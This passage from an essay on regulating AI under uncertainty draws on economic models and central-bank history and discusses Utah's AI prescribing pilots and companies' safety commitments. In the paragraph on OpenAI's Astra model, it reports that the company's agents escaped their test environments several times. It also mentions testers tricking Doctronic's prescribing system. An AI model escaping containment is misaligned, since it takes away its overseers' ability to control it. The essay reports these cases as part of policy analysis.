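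Some developers already limit their releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as the kind of test their model predicts. But the model also predicts that an unregulated developer will test on too many people or skip the test too often, because the developer counts only its own share of the harm.

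### A cap that moves with the evidence

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test gives everyone the same information, but a developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a policy that works no matter how much more the developer knows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive sandbox*. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product within set limits under a regulator's supervision. In their version, the developer can expand the technology untaxed up to a cap, but may not go beyond it. The regulator moves the cap as its own evidence changes.

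The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose again that a technology brings a gain of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 50 if it is not, and that the developer bears only half of any loss. The regulator would stop if the chance of harm were above 29 percent, but the developer would continue up to 44 percent. A year without accidents might lower the developer's estimate from 43 to 35 percent. The developer is right to feel more confident, but the risk is still too high for society, so it should stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that gradual release and learning from experience are the best way to make AI safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that a little learning can be worse than none, because a record without disasters encourages a developer to keep going when the public would want it to stop.

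The proof that the cap gives the best worst-case guarantee has three steps:

1. Suppose the developer stops before it reaches the cap. No tax has pushed it to stop, so it must have seen bad evidence. It is also more willing to take risks than the regulator, so the regulator would have wanted to stop too if it had seen the same evidence.
2. Suppose the developer goes all the way to the cap. The result is then the same as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself, using its own evidence.
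3. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by controlling the technology directly. No policy can guarantee more than that, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

A tax lacks the first property, since a developer may stop because of the tax without having seen any bad evidence, or may pay it and continue despite being only weakly optimistic.

The same reasoning explains why the regulator doesn't have to commit in advance. If the developer stops early, the regulator can infer bad news, so it has no reason to offer easier terms. If the developer reaches the cap, the cap is where the regulator wants it, given what it knows. With a tax, the regulator might be tempted to lower the rate to get a stalled developer moving, and a developer that expected this could stall on purpose. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among policies with the best worst-case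 guarantee, the adaptive sandbox is the only one a regulator will want to stick to at every stage.

In the 2024 and 2025 versions, the developer and the regulator learn only as the technology expands. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also let them learn as time passes, which combines Gans's assumption with that of Acemoglu and Lensman. The best policy is now a cap on how far the technology can expand by each date, which in effect limits its speed. For example, a regulator might allow a tenth of the market this year, four tenths next year if the evidence is good, and all of it the year after. If the evidence were bad, the regulator would stop further expansion but couldn't undo what had already happened, because the model treats the technology as irreversible.

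The proof needs one more step, since a developer may now stay below the cap just to wait for news. Waiting also benefits the public, because the technology will be at a lower level if the news is bad. A speed limit can also give society time to build defences before the technology is everywhere.

The guarantee holds whatever the developer might know and for a wide range of things it might want, but the regulator still needs its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. The worst-case reasoning is therefore narrower than minimax over every unknown, and if the regulator's estimate is badly wrong, the cap will be in the wrong place. The model also assumes a single developer whose progress the regulator can see. A cap on one country's companies does less good if a foreign rival keeps expanding, and an "amount" of AI is harder to measure than a number of patients. Koh and Sanguanmoo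 leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They also think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

### Experiments with the rules themselves

The models so far are about learning how dangerous a technology is. A regulator also needs to learn what its rules do, and small steps can be a poor way to find out. The economist Volker Wieland studied this problem for central banks in 2000. A bank that changes its interest rate only slightly can't tell the effect of the change from ordinary noise in the economy. Wieland found that the bank should therefore change the rate more than it would if it ignored learning, though usually still less than if it knew what the effect would be.

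The earlier example of Brainard's formula shows why. Each unit of a rule removes either 1 or 3 units of risk, the gap is 10, and the best response for a single year is 4. Suppose that outside events also move the risk by anything from −5 to 5, all equally likely, and that a new gap of 10 will appear next year. A first step of 0.5 units has a 10 percent chance of revealing how strong the rule is. A step of 4 has an 80 percent chance, and a step of 5 is certain to reveal it. Knowing the rule's strength would spare the regulator a loss of 20 next year. Over both years, the best first step is 4.4, between Brainard's 4 and the full response of 5.

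The regulator has to do enough to produce an effect it can observe, which corrects Blinder's advice to do a little less and watch what happens.

An agency can often learn more easily by comparing different rules at the same time. It could randomly give some AI models a 14-day hold before release and others a 30-day hold, then count the serious flaws that examiners find in each group. There may be too few frontier model releases in a year for a clear answer. The method is better suited to hospitals, schools, customer-service chatbots and other things that are numerous. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) likewise argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that society can find harms while it can still limit the damage.

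That argument depends on small experiments doing only small harm. In this section's first example, a pilot in a tenth of the country risked a tenth of the loss. Suppose instead that a single copy of the product could do the full damage of 50, as might be true of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The pilot's value then drops from 13.6 to about 4.6, which is less than the value of immediate release. If the possible loss is 1,000 rather than 50, the pilot and the full release are each worth about −185, and the regulator should allow neither.

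For such dangers, a regulator has to learn without exposing the public, for instance by running tests on isolated computers or giving a model to a few vetted experts. If the regulator can learn the truth this way within a year, waiting is still worth 14.4, however large the possible loss. Spending on better laboratory tests is therefore most valuable for harms too severe to discover through public use.

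### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is running a trial of the safer kind. Fortune (2026) reported that the state began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions in December 2025, and that physician groups had objected. The system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes supervision that loosens as the trial goes on, with doctors checking the system's decisions as it makes them for the first 250 patients and only after it has made them for the next 1,000.

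In October 2026, Utah went further and approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that supervision has three stages. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

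These pilots have most of the features that the models support. The state can end them, a single mistake affects one patient, and the most dangerous uses are prohibited. Doctronic's system, for example, may not prescribe controlled drugs or change a patient's treatment. Utah also doesn't appear to be rushing through the stages. About three months after the launch, doctors still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and where doctors had disagreed with the system, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most.

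A clean record in a pilot of a few hundred patients is only modest evidence of safety. If doctors find no serious errors among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. A fault that harms one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not go unseen in the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but a pilot with blood thinners would need many more patients before doctors stopped checking each decision.

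Utah's announced thresholds are numbers of patients. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the cap changes with what the regulator has learned, so 100 reviews full of disagreements would not be enough to move to the next stage. Utah could work this way, since it has the power to require changes if it sees a risk. It would be better to state in advance what rate of disagreement would stop the loosening, because officials who have promoted a pilot may find it hard to admit that the results are bad.

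Utah is also learning about harms before benefits. After three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Putting safety first is reasonable, but a decision to expand requires evidence on both harms and benefits. A small error rate might be worth accepting if patients who use the system miss fewer doses than similar patients who rely on a doctor's office, but without that improvement, even a tiny error rate might be too high.

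Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" and urges wariness as similar pilots follow. Some dangers grow with scale, which is one reason for wariness. Outside testers found that deliberate attempts to trick Doctronic's system might succeed, although the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary patients unlikely. Few people have much reason to attack a system with a few hundred users. If it handled most of the state's prescription renewals, more people would try, and fewer doctors might have time to notice.

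## What happens when AI companies expect the regulator to hesitate?

Brainard's case for a smaller step assumes that the gap doesn't depend on what people expect the regulator to do. Central banks can't assume this, because firms that expect inflation raise their prices in advance and so cause some of it. Dupraz and colleagues showed that a central bank known for taking smaller steps can end up moving interest rates as far as a bolder bank would, yet still miss its target by more than it was willing to accept. They call this the *cautiousness bias*.

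### The cautiousness bias in numbers

Suppose that companies take on extra risk when they expect a weak rule, so that every unit of risk they expect the regulator to leave adds one more unit. If the original gap is x and companies expect a miss of m, the regulator faces a gap of x + m. It can't change what they already expect, so it applies Brainard's formula to the larger gap and, on average, closes a share α of it:

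α = k²/(k² + s²)

Companies that understand the regulator will expect exactly the miss that this produces:

m = (1 − α)(x + m)

Solving for m, and then for the response r, gives:

m = (s²/k²)x

r = α(x + m)/k = x/k

This is the full response, however large the regulator's doubt. The doubt now affects only the size of the miss.

In the earlier example, the gap is 10, the average effect is 2 and the variance is 1, so α is 0.8. If expectations are fixed, the regulator chooses a response of 4 and leaves 2 units of the gap open. If companies foresee those 2 units, the gap becomes 12 and the regulator leaves 2.4 open. If they foresee that, the gap becomes 12.4, and so on until the unclosed part settles at 2.5 and the response at 5.

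| Case | Response | Average miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small step that companies don't foresee | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Small step that companies foresee | 5 | 2.5 | 31.25 |
| Full response that companies believe in advance | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The regulator can't solve this problem by deciding to be bolder once the gap has grown. Closing a gap of 12.5 would take a response of 6.25, with an expected loss of 39, compared with 31 under attenuation, so attenuation still looks better at that point. The regulator needed to convince companies beforehand that it would respond in full. This is the difference between *discretion*, deciding afresh each time, and *commitment*, binding oneself in advance to a stated response. Dupraz and colleagues conclude that a central bank would often do better to commit.

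The bias doesn't arise if the gap comes as a surprise, because nobody has planned around the regulator's reaction. Even a central bank that can commit should respond less strongly to surprises. In a version of the model where businesses learn gradually, the bank can take a smaller step at first but must eventually respond in full. An AI regulator would therefore have more reason to hold back in response to an unexpected incident than to a danger that companies have discussed for years.

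### How much of this applies to AI?

A developer that expects light rules may spend less on safeguards and build more products around a model that a strict regulator would have held back. It may also lobby harder, because a hesitant regulator is easier to dissuade. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies have increasingly presented themselves as essential to national security, a framing it says encourages acceleration rather than regulation.

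But no one has shown that each unit of expected leniency adds a whole unit of AI risk. If it adds half a unit, the response in the example is 4.4, the miss is 2.2 and the expected loss is 24.7. Promising the full response gives a slightly higher loss of 25, although promising a response of about 4.7 would do better than either. The regulator does better to ignore its doubt entirely only if companies add more than about 0.53 units of risk for each unit of leniency they expect.

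Greater doubt about the rule makes the bias worse. If s is as large as k, which may well be true of AI rules, and companies add a whole unit, the miss is 10, as large as the gap at the start, even though the regulator responds in full. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) warns that the model is too simplified to estimate the harm even for monetary policy, so these figures show only that the outcome depends heavily on how companies react.

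### Evidence that companies anticipate AI rules

The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns companies that use AI rather than those that build frontier models. In the best experiment, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than a thousand American managers online. Different groups read about a possible federal law on algorithms, the rules of a particular agency, a data privacy law, or existing law that covers AI. The managers then said how important various ethical issues were and how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year.

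Brookings' summary of the study, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that all four groups of managers who read about regulation gave more weight to safety and planned to adopt less AI than managers who had read nothing about it. Planned adoption fell more at smaller firms. So the prospect of a law can affect managers' plans. But a reminder of existing law also reduced planned adoption, which suggests that some of the effect came from simply making managers think about the law. The survey also measured intentions, which managers can easily abandon.

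*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, finds that staff use both existing and upcoming rules, including the EU AI Act, to persuade their employers to pay for responsible AI work. The EU's postponement of some of those rules may have weakened that argument. In a survey by the law firm Dentons, reported by Startups Magazine, 69 percent of respondents said they were delaying important AI investments because they expected more regulation. Dentons sells advice on regulation, and the respondents' stated reason for delay may not be the real one.

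The closest case at a frontier developer is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for its own models. Anthropic (2026) named "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This looks like the mechanism in the model, since a company promised less partly because it didn't expect governments to restrain its rivals. But this is one company's account of its own motives, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

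### When companies expect a harsh regulator

A reputation for harshness can also widen the gap. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and the businesses that use its system. The provider may spend too little on safety because its customers receive some of the benefit. A minimum standard raises that spending, but a strict one may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday failures, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophes.

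Companies may also rush to act before a rule takes effect. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina were more likely to cut down their pines, and cut them younger, if a protected woodpecker lived nearby, because its arrival on their land would have restricted logging. An AI developer could publish a model's weights just before a ban. If companies brought forward half a unit of risk for each unit of response the regulator announced, announcing a response of 5 would add 2.5 units of risk before the rule began. A regulator could reduce the rush by applying the rule to every model released after the announcement, but companies would then have to comply with a rule whose wording might still change.

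The threat of companies moving abroad can deter regulation even if none of them move. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Once in office, it didn't fully commit to a bill in the first parliamentary session. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that one reason may have been fear of losing investment from companies that could easily go elsewhere.

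Strict rules also give companies a reason to hide what they know. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports Anthropic's own argument that its earlier policy had this flaw. Declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues less direct methods that companies might use under the EU AI Act. They could arrange to fall outside the law, claim an exemption or keep out of the categories that receive the most scrutiny. The paper doesn't establish how often companies use these methods.

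### Laws that wait for a condition

A legislature can try to settle expectations by passing a trigger law, which takes effect only if a stated condition is met. The Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, an opinion article by a law professor at Penn State, proposes several for AI. Mounting job losses, for example, could automatically bring extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich. American states have already passed trigger laws on abortion, rent control and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

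A trigger law reduces hesitation because nobody has to find the political will to act when its condition is met. Companies also know in advance what will happen. But legislators could change the law at any time, which the article lists as an advantage, and this gives companies a reason to lobby for repeal as the trigger approaches.

The condition is the harder part because governments have no measure of a model's ability to help build a biological weapon that is comparable to their monthly employment figures. The article would leave disputes about triggers to the courts, which could take longer to rule than the few months developers take to replace a model. A legislature could instead apply the stricter rules whenever a developer can't show that its model is below the threshold. This would protect the public during the dispute but restrict some harmless models.

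### Have companies kept their if-then commitments?

AI companies have tested this idea on themselves through *if-then commitments*, in which a company promises to add specified safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

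Some of these promises had real effects. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top cyberattack level in its framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company isolated its test systems, restricted the model's access to networks and halted work that didn't meet the new controls. But the commitment took effect late, because OpenAI's agents had already escaped from their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, although safeguards had been deliberately lowered.

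On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and said that the model required stronger safeguards. OpenAI released the model within days, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The company formally kept its promise, but it had itself written the threshold, judged whether the model met it and decided which safeguards were enough. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) notes that OpenAI has added a clause letting it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

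Anthropic loosened its promise more openly. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and the February 2026 version dropped this. The company said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. The new policy also turned protection against theft by foreign governments, which the old one would have required at higher levels, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

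Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. But on balance they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They add that the old promise was never firm, because a footnote let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists four more versions between February and July 8. In July, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

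Companies seem to have kept the promises they could carry out alone without too much sacrifice, and loosened those that might have put them behind their rivals. Keeping promises that could put a company behind requires a law that binds everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), now calls for such a law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

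A company can also act without a promise. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had also met a non-binding goal early by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters. But a voluntary pause does little to change expectations, because rivals can't count on it happening or know how long it will last.

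### A regulator who discounts its own doubts

In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested a way to get some of the benefits of commitment without a binding rule. Governments are tempted to let inflation rise to boost employment, and the public comes to expect it. Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Dupraz and colleagues adapt the idea to their own problem. In their version, the appointee worries less than the public about the uncertain effects of policy.

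Suppose an AI regulator gives the variance in Brainard's formula half its normal weight. If companies foresee a gap of 10, the expected loss falls from 31.3 to 26.6, because they expect the regulator to miss by only 1.25. If the gap is a surprise, the regulator reacts too strongly and the expected loss rises from 20 to 21. If companies foresee half of all gaps, the average loss falls from 25.6 to 23.8. A regulator that ignored its doubt completely would have an expected loss of 25 whether or not companies foresaw the gap, so going that far is best only if they foresee every gap.

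Such a regulator needn't be more afraid of AI than the public is. One who wanted less risk than the public does would restrict AI too much even when the rule's effect was certain. The appointment also works only if companies notice it and expect the person to stay. It doesn't reduce hesitation that has other causes, such as a small staff or weak legal powers.

### When the promise rests on a wrong model

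Commitment prevents a regulator from backing down, but also from correcting a mistake. In *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem by simulating the American economy under two fixed rules for interest rates, starting from high inflation and low unemployment. If the economy develops as forecast, the rule that moves rates gradually does better, because it controls inflation about as well as the other rule with smaller swings in unemployment. If a recession comes instead, the gradual rule cuts rates too slowly, and unemployment rises further than under the other rule. They conclude that no simple rule does well in every setting.

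In the AI example, promising the full response reduces the expected loss from 31.3 to 25. But if the danger disappears for a reason nobody foresaw, such as a new defence against cyberattacks, the promised response of 5 still restricts AI by 10 units on average. The expected loss is then 125, while a regulator with discretion would lose almost nothing. The promise is worthwhile only if the chance of such an unforeseen change is below about 5 percent.

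The opposite mistake can undermine the promise. If each unit of the rule removes only 1 unit of risk, the promised response leaves 5 units. Suppose companies realise this and add half a unit of risk for every unit they expect to remain. The remaining risk then grows to 10 units, and the regulator has bound itself not to respond.

An escape clause would allow corrections, but it would also bring back the doubt that the commitment was meant to remove. Anthropic's clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency". A later version applied whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is common in a competitive industry. A clause would be more credible if an outside party decided when to use it.

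Central banks mostly commit to a goal, such as bringing inflation back to 2 percent, without promising a particular interest rate. An AI regulator could similarly promise to keep a risk below a stated level and strengthen its rule until it succeeded. It could then raise its response from 5 to 10 if the rule turned out to be half as strong as expected. But without an official index of AI risk, the public couldn't easily check whether the regulator had kept its promise.

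## When have central banks made a crisis worse?

Central banks have made crises worse both by doing too little and by doing too much. In most of the best-known cases, officials were confident of something that turned out to be false, rather than cautious because they were unsure what their policy would do.

### The bank runs of 1930 to 1933

Between 1929 and 1933, American output fell by nearly 30 percent and unemployment rose from about 3 percent to nearly 25 percent. Bernanke (2004), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in his speech *Money, Gold, and the Great Depression* that about half of the country's banks closed or merged between December 1930 and March 1933. Few depositors had insurance, and the last to withdraw could lose their savings, so a rumour could ruin a sound bank by making depositors rush to withdraw first.

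The Federal Reserve could have lent banks the cash to pay their depositors, but many of its officials thought it shouldn't. According to Bernanke, some believed that weak banks had to fail before the banking system could recover. Others thought policy was already generous because interest rates were very low, but they overlooked the effect of falling prices. When prices fall by nearly 10 percent a year, a borrower who pays 2 percent interest also repays the loan in dollars that buy more, so the real cost is about 12 percent.

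In September 1931, Britain stopped exchanging pounds for a fixed amount of gold. Foreigners feared the United States would do the same, and within six weeks they had reduced its gold stock by $725 million. Meanwhile, Americans were withdrawing cash from their banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised the rate at which it lent to banks from 1.5 to 2.5 percent on October 9, and to 3.5 percent a week later. In *The Course of Money, Income, Prices, Velocity, and Interest Rates*, Friedman and Schwartz (1965) call this the sharpest rise in so short a time in the Federal Reserve System's history.

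The loss of gold stopped by the end of the month. But the higher rate also made it more expensive for banks to borrow the cash their depositors wanted. In October alone, 522 banks closed. A total of 1,860 closed between August 1931 and January 1932, while the stock of money, meaning cash and bank deposits, shrank by 12 percent.

The rate rise did so much harm because banks hurt one another when they tried to save themselves. A bank that needed cash sold bonds, which lowered the price of the bonds that other banks held. According to an internal memorandum from January 1932, which Friedman and Schwartz quote, government bonds fell 10 percent and high-grade corporate bonds fell 20 percent over a few months. Banks that had only been short of cash could therefore end up owing more than they owned.

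Walter Bagehot, a Victorian writer on banking, recommended a high interest rate to stop a loss of gold abroad and generous lending to stop a panic at home. The Federal Reserve faced both dangers, but Friedman and Schwartz (1965) complain in *Alternative Policies* that it followed only the first half of this advice. It could have raised its rate and also bought government bonds, which would have put cash into the banks.

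Friedman and Schwartz estimate how $1 billion of Federal Reserve bond purchases would have changed the money stock at different times. In the first ten months of 1930, before the bank runs began, the purchases would have turned a 2 percent fall into a rise of about 7 percent. In the five months after August 1931, they would have cut a 12 percent fall by only somewhat more than half. The estimates are rough because nobody knows how banks and depositors would have reacted. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve bought about $1 billion of bonds in 1932. The economy steadied, then relapsed after the purchases stopped.

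### Could the Federal Reserve have done more?

Some of the Federal Reserve's defenders blame the gold standard. The law required the country's banknotes to be backed by gold or certain kinds of commercial loans, and E. A. Goldenweiser, the Fed's research director at the time, later wrote that this requirement had prevented larger bond purchases. Friedman and Schwartz reply that the Fed still had more than $800 million of gold to spare in October 1931, after the huge outflow. They also found that the officials who raised the problem had nearly always opposed the purchases for other reasons.

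Later research mostly supports them. Bordo, Choudhri and Schwartz (2002), in *Was Expansionary Monetary Policy Feasible During the Great Contraction?*, simulated large purchases in the winter of 1930 and in the autumn of 1931, and found that either would have averted the panics without endangering the link to gold. Schwartz was defending her earlier conclusion, but Hsieh and Romer (2001), in *Was the Federal Reserve Fettered?*, reached a similar one from different evidence. They found little sign that investors expected a devaluation during the purchases of 1932. They attribute the end of the programme to a flawed model of monetary policy and to conflict among the twelve regional Reserve Banks.

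A more basic objection is that cash can't rescue a bank whose borrowers have gone bankrupt. If most banks failed because the Depression had made their loans worthless, the Federal Reserve could have done little for them. National figures can't show whether that was the case, since falling incomes and bank failures cause each other, so economists needed to compare similar banks under different policies.

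### The Mississippi experiment

*Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) compares two central bank policies within Mississippi. When the government created the Federal Reserve, it put the southern half of the state under the Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the northern half under the Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Atlanta's policy was to lend freely in a panic. St. Louis held that credit should shrink when business shrinks, and it required banks to hand over $2 of their safest assets for every $1 they borrowed in cash.

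Both halves of Mississippi had the same banking laws, the same state examiners and much the same cotton economy. The two Reserve Banks had also chosen their policies before the Depression, for reasons that had little to do with Mississippi, so comparing the two halves is close to a proper experiment.

In November 1930, a large financial company in Tennessee collapsed and set off bank runs in several states. The runs reached Mississippi on December 19. The Atlanta Fed's lending to banks rose to 40 percent above its level before the collapse, while the St. Louis Fed's lending fell. The table shows the share of Mississippi's banks that stopped paying depositors, even temporarily, and the share that closed permanently.

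| Year (July to June) | Stopped paying, Atlanta half | Stopped paying, St. Louis half | Closed for good, Atlanta half | Closed for good, St. Louis half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| 1930–31 | 14.2% | 39.5% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| 1931–32 | 14.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |

Before the panic, banks in the northern, St. Louis half did slightly better than those in the southern half, so they were not weaker to begin with. In July 1931, the St. Louis Fed eased its terms and began to lend more freely, and the large difference between the two halves disappeared.

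Examiners had judged the assets to be good at 55 percent of the banks that stopped paying during the panic in the St. Louis half, but at only 25 percent of those in the Atlanta half. By lending freely, the Atlanta Reserve Bank seems to have saved many sound banks, so that most of the failures were of unsound ones. The banks repaid their loans, and the Reserve Bank made a profit.

The damage spread beyond the banks. Between 1929 and 1933, the number of wholesale firms fell by 35 percent in the northern half and by 18 percent in the southern half. Richardson and Troost link much of the decline in wholesale trade to banks that closed for good in the panic of 1930 and 1931, but not to banks that closed at other times.

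The Mississippi experiment covers only the first wave of panics, in a farming state with small banks. Jalil (2012), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, repeated the comparison in counties along the border of the whole Atlanta district. Atlanta's policies led to 32 to 48 percent fewer banks suspending payments. That is less than the 64 percent difference in Mississippi's raw figures, but still a large effect for a policy that any of the twelve Reserve Banks could have followed.

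### The tightening of 1936 and 1937

By 1936 the economy was recovering, and gold from Europe had left American banks with far more reserves than the law required. Federal Reserve officials feared that the banks would suddenly lend this money and cause inflation. They therefore doubled the reserves that member banks had to hold, in three steps between August 1936 and May 1937.

The Federal Reserve raised reserve requirements carefully. Before the last two increases, its staff studied whether banks could meet the new requirements and found that nearly all of them could by moving money they already had. In a January 1937 memorandum, the staff told the Board that it could act with "definite assurance that it will not arrest recovery" (Calomiris, Mason and Wheelock, 2023, *Did Doubling Reserve Requirements Cause the 1937-38 Recession?*), but a severe recession began within months.

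Irwin (2011), in *Gold Sterilization and the Recession of 1937-38*, reports that output fell 11 percent and industrial production fell 30 percent in less than a year. Unemployment rose from 9.2 to 12.5 percent, and the recession delayed recovery from the Depression by two years.

Friedman and Schwartz put much of the blame on the reserve requirements, and most textbooks followed them. Only members of the Federal Reserve had to obey the new rule, so Calomiris and colleagues tested this claim by comparing as many as 107 member banks with non-member banks of similar size in the same town or state. Between 1935 and 1937, lending grew about as fast in both groups. Members with few spare reserves did lend less, but those with plenty made up for it.

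The finding rules out the usual account, that the rule forced member banks to cut their loans. But the comparison can't detect harm that reached both groups equally. For example, if member banks sold bonds to meet the requirement, borrowing could have become more expensive for everyone.

Irwin blames a different policy, set by the Treasury rather than the central bank. Until December 1936, the Treasury in effect created money to buy the gold that came into the country. It then began paying with borrowed money or taxes, a practice called *sterilisation*, so the gold no longer added to the money supply. The monetary base (cash and bank reserves) had been growing by about 17 percent a year, but it stopped growing in 1937.

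The timing of the recovery fits Irwin's account. The Treasury began to release its gold in April 1938 and the recession ended in June, although the Federal Reserve had reversed only a small part of its increase in reserve requirements. But the timing is weak evidence because the government had also raised taxes and stopped paying a large bonus to war veterans. Irwin cites an estimate that changes in the budget reduced demand by 2.5 percent of output in 1938.

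If Calomiris and colleagues and Irwin are both right, the staff memorandum was correct about the Federal Reserve's own rule but wrong about the recovery. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury had acted on the same fear of inflation within months of each other, and the Federal Reserve had not told the Treasury about its first increase. The Federal Reserve took small steps and checked the results, but this did not protect the economy because its staff checked only the effect of their own steps.

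Officials were also slow to see the change. In June 1937, when the economy was at or near its peak, the Federal Reserve's policy committee still thought gold inflows were its most important problem. The Treasury continued to sterilise gold until February 1938.

### The inflation of the 1970s

American inflation was below 2 percent in 1965 and above 14 percent in early 1980. To bring it down, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to nearly 20 percent, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in 1982.

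For most of this period, officials believed that the economy had room to grow. Powell compares their estimates of the natural rate of unemployment with modern ones and finds that the officials' estimates were far too low. Unemployment seemed too high, so officials hesitated to raise interest rates, but in most years employers were short of workers and pay was adding to inflation.

Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, reconstructed the data that officials had at the time. In papers published in 2003 and 2004, he argued that they had responded to inflation forecasts about as firmly as their successors did, but had reacted too strongly to spare capacity that didn't exist.

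A more active policy does more harm when officials mismeasure the natural rate of unemployment. Suppose the natural rate is 6 percent, officials believe it is 4.5 percent, and unemployment is 5.5 percent. They see one point too much unemployment when there is half a point too little. If they lower the interest rate by one point for each point of excess unemployment they see, the interest rate ends up 1.5 points too low. If they respond half as strongly, it ends up 0.75 points too low.

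Other economists think the Federal Reserve did too little. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated in 2000 that before 1979 it raised its interest rate by only about 0.8 points for each extra point of expected inflation. Borrowing therefore became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose, which encouraged more spending and more inflation. After 1979, it raised the rate by about 2 points for each extra point. Schnabel also calls the weak response a key reason American inflation lasted so long.

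The two sides disagree partly because they use different data. Clarida and colleagues used revised figures, whereas Orphanides used the figures officials had at the time, which are the better guide to what officials were trying to do. But Orphanides's account doesn't explain why officials trusted their estimates for so long despite repeated evidence from inflation that they were wrong. Politics may be part of the reason, since President Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve for easy money before the 1972 election.

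Orphanides's account also implies that central banks should respond less to spare capacity, which is hard to measure, while the other account implies that they should respond more to inflation, which is easier to measure. A central bank can do both. Powell's diagnosis combines the two accounts, since he thinks officials put too much weight on the natural rate and too little on signs that people had come to expect inflation.

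### Why waiting worked in the 1990s

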